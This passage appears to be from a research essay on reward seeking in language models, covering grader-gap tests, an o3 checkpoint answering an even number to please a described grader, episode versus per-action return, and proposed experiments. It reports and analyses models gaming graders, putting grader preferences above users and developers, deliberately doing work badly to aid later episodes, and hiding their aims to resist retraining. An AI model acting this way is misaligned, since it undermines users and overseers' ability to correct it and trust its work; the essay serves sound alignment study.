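The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a general habit of doing what they believed the grader wanted. The measurements also fit Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

### Wanting reward for its own sake

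The gap shows that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but it doesn't show why. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval protects some other aim, for example by keeping training from changing that aim. A model with either motive would follow the grader in these tests.

In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the same team say they think current models mostly want to please the grader for its own sake. But their results also fit the other explanation, that models want approval as a means to something else. They suggest changing a different belief, about whether the grader has any power over what the model could achieve later. A model that wanted approval only as a means should care less about a grader without that power.

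The results also don't meet Turner's stricter definition of an agent that aims at reward. A program with comprehensions does the same job as one with loops, so the model never has to choose between reward and a finished task in the coding tests. Højmark and colleagues describe an example that comes closer. A late checkpoint of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. However, it could have read the stray data as part of its instructions, and one example doesn't establish a reliable preference.

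The evidence of growth is also limited because it comes from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Training on thousands of invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. A small gap is hard to interpret, because a model may have learned the contents of the documents but not recall them while writing a program.

Even so, the measurements count against the strongest reading of Turner's view, that reward only builds habits and aims unrelated to reward. At least some trained models consider the grader's preferences and sometimes put them above those of users or developers.

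### Reward on the episode and return on the action

A model that seeks reward may be pursuing any of several quantities. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen distinguishes between seeking reward on the episode and seeking the return on an action. A model that seeks reward on the episode chooses every action to raise the reward for the whole episode. A model that seeks the return on an action chooses each action to raise only the return from that step onward, which is what training uses to reinforce the action.

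Language models often receive a single reward R at the end of an episode, with γ = 1. The return is then R at every step, so the two models behave identically and training can't favour either.

When rewards come at several steps, a model that aims for the largest total reward in an episode can act differently from one that aims for the largest discounted return. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now, or wait and get 5 at the next step, and that training uses γ = 0.5. The first model will wait. But waiting has a return of only 2.5, so training reinforces taking the 3. More generally, reward affects the network only through the return, so a model that aims for the return aims for what gets its actions reinforced. Mallen thinks training may favour such a model for this reason.

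Having several rewards in an episode isn't enough to make the two models choose differently. Without discounting, the return on an action is the total for the episode minus the rewards already received. The agent can't change rewards it has already received, so both models still choose alike. Ordinary exponential discounting doesn't make an agent's actions conflict with each other either. As the comparison with hyperbolic discounting showed, an exponential discounter never reverses its preferences, so at each step it can safely leave later choices for later.

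Actions do conflict when training evaluates them by different standards. Yeo and colleagues, for example, used a discount factor of 1 for correct answers and 0.999 for their repetition penalty. Suppose that repeating a passage would raise the expected correctness reward by 0.5 and incur a penalty of 1. From 1,000 tokens earlier, the penalty counts for only 0.37, so the repetition has a net value of 0.13. At the token that would begin the repetition, the penalty counts in full and the net value is −0.5. If the model chose each token only to maximize that token's own return, it would choose the early token to make the repetition more likely and the later token to avoid it.

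PPO's limit on the size of updates can have a similar effect, because beyond some point a higher return brings no further reinforcement. Suppose any advantage above 3 has the same effect as an advantage of 3. A gamble with an even chance of an advantage of 10 or 0 has an expected advantage of 5, but on average it brings only half as much reinforcement as a certain advantage of 3. Training would then favour a model that pursues good returns but gives no weight to how far they exceed that point.

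MONA, which gives each step its own approval, would also favour models that seek the return on an action, though it wouldn't necessarily produce them. Such models might be safer, because a single action can rarely do much damage. Redwood Research is only partly reassured by this, because a model that gained control of the reward at a late action could share it with the earlier actions that had helped. Seeking the return on the late action would give the model no reason to share, but it would lose almost nothing by doing so, and even a slight regard for the other actions might be enough to make it cooperate across them.

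The idea is also less convincing when each action is a single token, since a model can do little reasoning about what would raise the return on one token. It could still have habits that generally raise that return without reasoning about each token.

### Where an episode ends

A model that seeks reward on the episode has no reason to plan beyond the end of that episode. An episode consists of the actions that share a reward, so it may not match a single conversation. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for an honest account of how it did it, the work and the account are two episodes. Many conversations that contribute to one result and share the reward for it form a single episode. LaMer credits an action in the first attempt with rewards from the second and third, so the three attempts form one episode.

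The same motive can therefore lead to different plans. A model that expects a reward after writing one program has little to gain from a plan that takes a month, but one that regards its entire period of use as a single episode could gain from plans that last that long.

After training, there may be no reward, and nobody knows what a reward seeker would do then. It might carry on as if it were still in training, perhaps because it can't rule out that it is. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the possibility that seeking reward may instead stop making sense to the model and lead it to reconsider its aims, with unpredictable results.

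### Would a reward seeker care about later episodes?

A model might also want reward for other episodes, such as those of future copies of itself. Suppose it acts to maximise

own reward + w · (reward in other episodes)

where w is the weight it gives to other episodes. If w is zero, the model is an on-episode reward seeker, and if w is above zero, it is a beyond-episode one. The discount factor doesn't determine w. Even with γ = 1, training gives full weight to the last reward of an episode and none to the first reward of the next.

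If nothing the model does can affect other episodes, w makes no difference to its behaviour. Training on isolated tasks therefore can't remove a concern for later episodes that the model already has. It may well have one, because people usually write about an AI system as one thing with one name, not as thousands of separate conversations. Developers may strengthen this by training a stable character that all copies share. When such a model starts to seek reward, it could naturally take "my reward" to mean the reward of every copy. A little evidence for this comes from a model that researchers had trained to cheat, which did a piece of work badly in a way that could help only later episodes.

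When episodes do affect one another, caring about the others lowers a model's reward in its own episode. Suppose several copies work on the same program, and each earns reward for its own part. Helping another copy lowers a model's own reward by 0.1 and raises the other copy's by 0.3. A model with w above one third will help, but its training depends only on its own reward, so the loss of 0.1 makes helping less likely. (If the copies shared one reward for the finished program, their work would be a single episode, and an on-episode reward seeker would help too.) Training of this kind may become more common, because developers want models that can work together.

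Thinking about later episodes also takes extra tokens, which a discount penalises. With no discount, such thinking reduces reward less, mainly through length limits and mistakes, such as giving up reward for a later benefit that never arrives.

A model that cares about later episodes might respond to these pressures in two ways. It might stop caring about them, which could be a small change, since the model would still want reward and would only have to narrow its idea of whose reward counts. Or it might keep its aim but act as if it cared only about the present episode, because it expects training to change the aim otherwise. This takes skill and restraint. Restraint is harder for a model that wants reward for other copies of itself than for one that wants something unavailable in training, because it may often have chances to get what it wants. Each time it takes one, training weakens the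 aim.

Other considerations make a model more likely to care about later episodes. Such a model would care whether developers release it, so it has a reason to impress them beforehand. The concern could also develop gradually, since a slight interest in later rewards barely changes what a model does in the present episode, and training may not stop it from growing. A model that reflects on its aims might also find the boundary between episodes arbitrary. Developers can encourage this concern by regularly copying the most successful versions, as in the recommendation system example.

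In March 2026, researchers who weighed these arguments tentatively put the probability of on-episode reward seeking at 55% for near-future models that seek reward. They gave 25% to models that care about later episodes and protect that aim during training, and 20% to models that care about later episodes but don't protect the aim. These numbers are judgements, based partly on guesses that near-future models won't be very good at protecting their aims and that a model's idea of itself is easy to change.

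### Missing experiments on reward timing

The 11 problems that Højmark and colleagues list don't include the timing of reward. To test its effect directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same total reward. Some copies would get it all at the end and others in instalments, with and without discounting. The researchers would then measure each copy's grader gap. They would have to compare copies of similar ability, because timing also affects how well a model learns, and a more capable model may be better at working out what the grader rewards.

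Testing Mallen's distinction would require tasks in which a model can accept a lower return for an early step to raise the total for the episode. If training with separate credit for each step made models less willing to make this trade, even on new tasks with a single reward at the end, then the training would have changed what they pursue as well as what they do in training.

The method of opposite beliefs could also help measure how far ahead a reward seeker looks. One copy of a model could learn that the grader scores each task separately, while another learns that it scores a month of work together. Both would choose between finishing the present task quickly and leaving useful notes for the next one. An on-episode reward seeker should leave notes only if it believes the tasks share a reward, while a beyond-episode one might leave them under either belief. A model that aims only to be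 helpful might also leave notes under either belief, so the test would be most informative for models that have already shown a large grader gap.

Finally, researchers could train some copies on isolated episodes and others on episodes that affect one another. They could then offer each copy a little less reward for itself in exchange for more reward in a later episode. If the arguments above are right, the copies trained on isolated episodes should accept more often.
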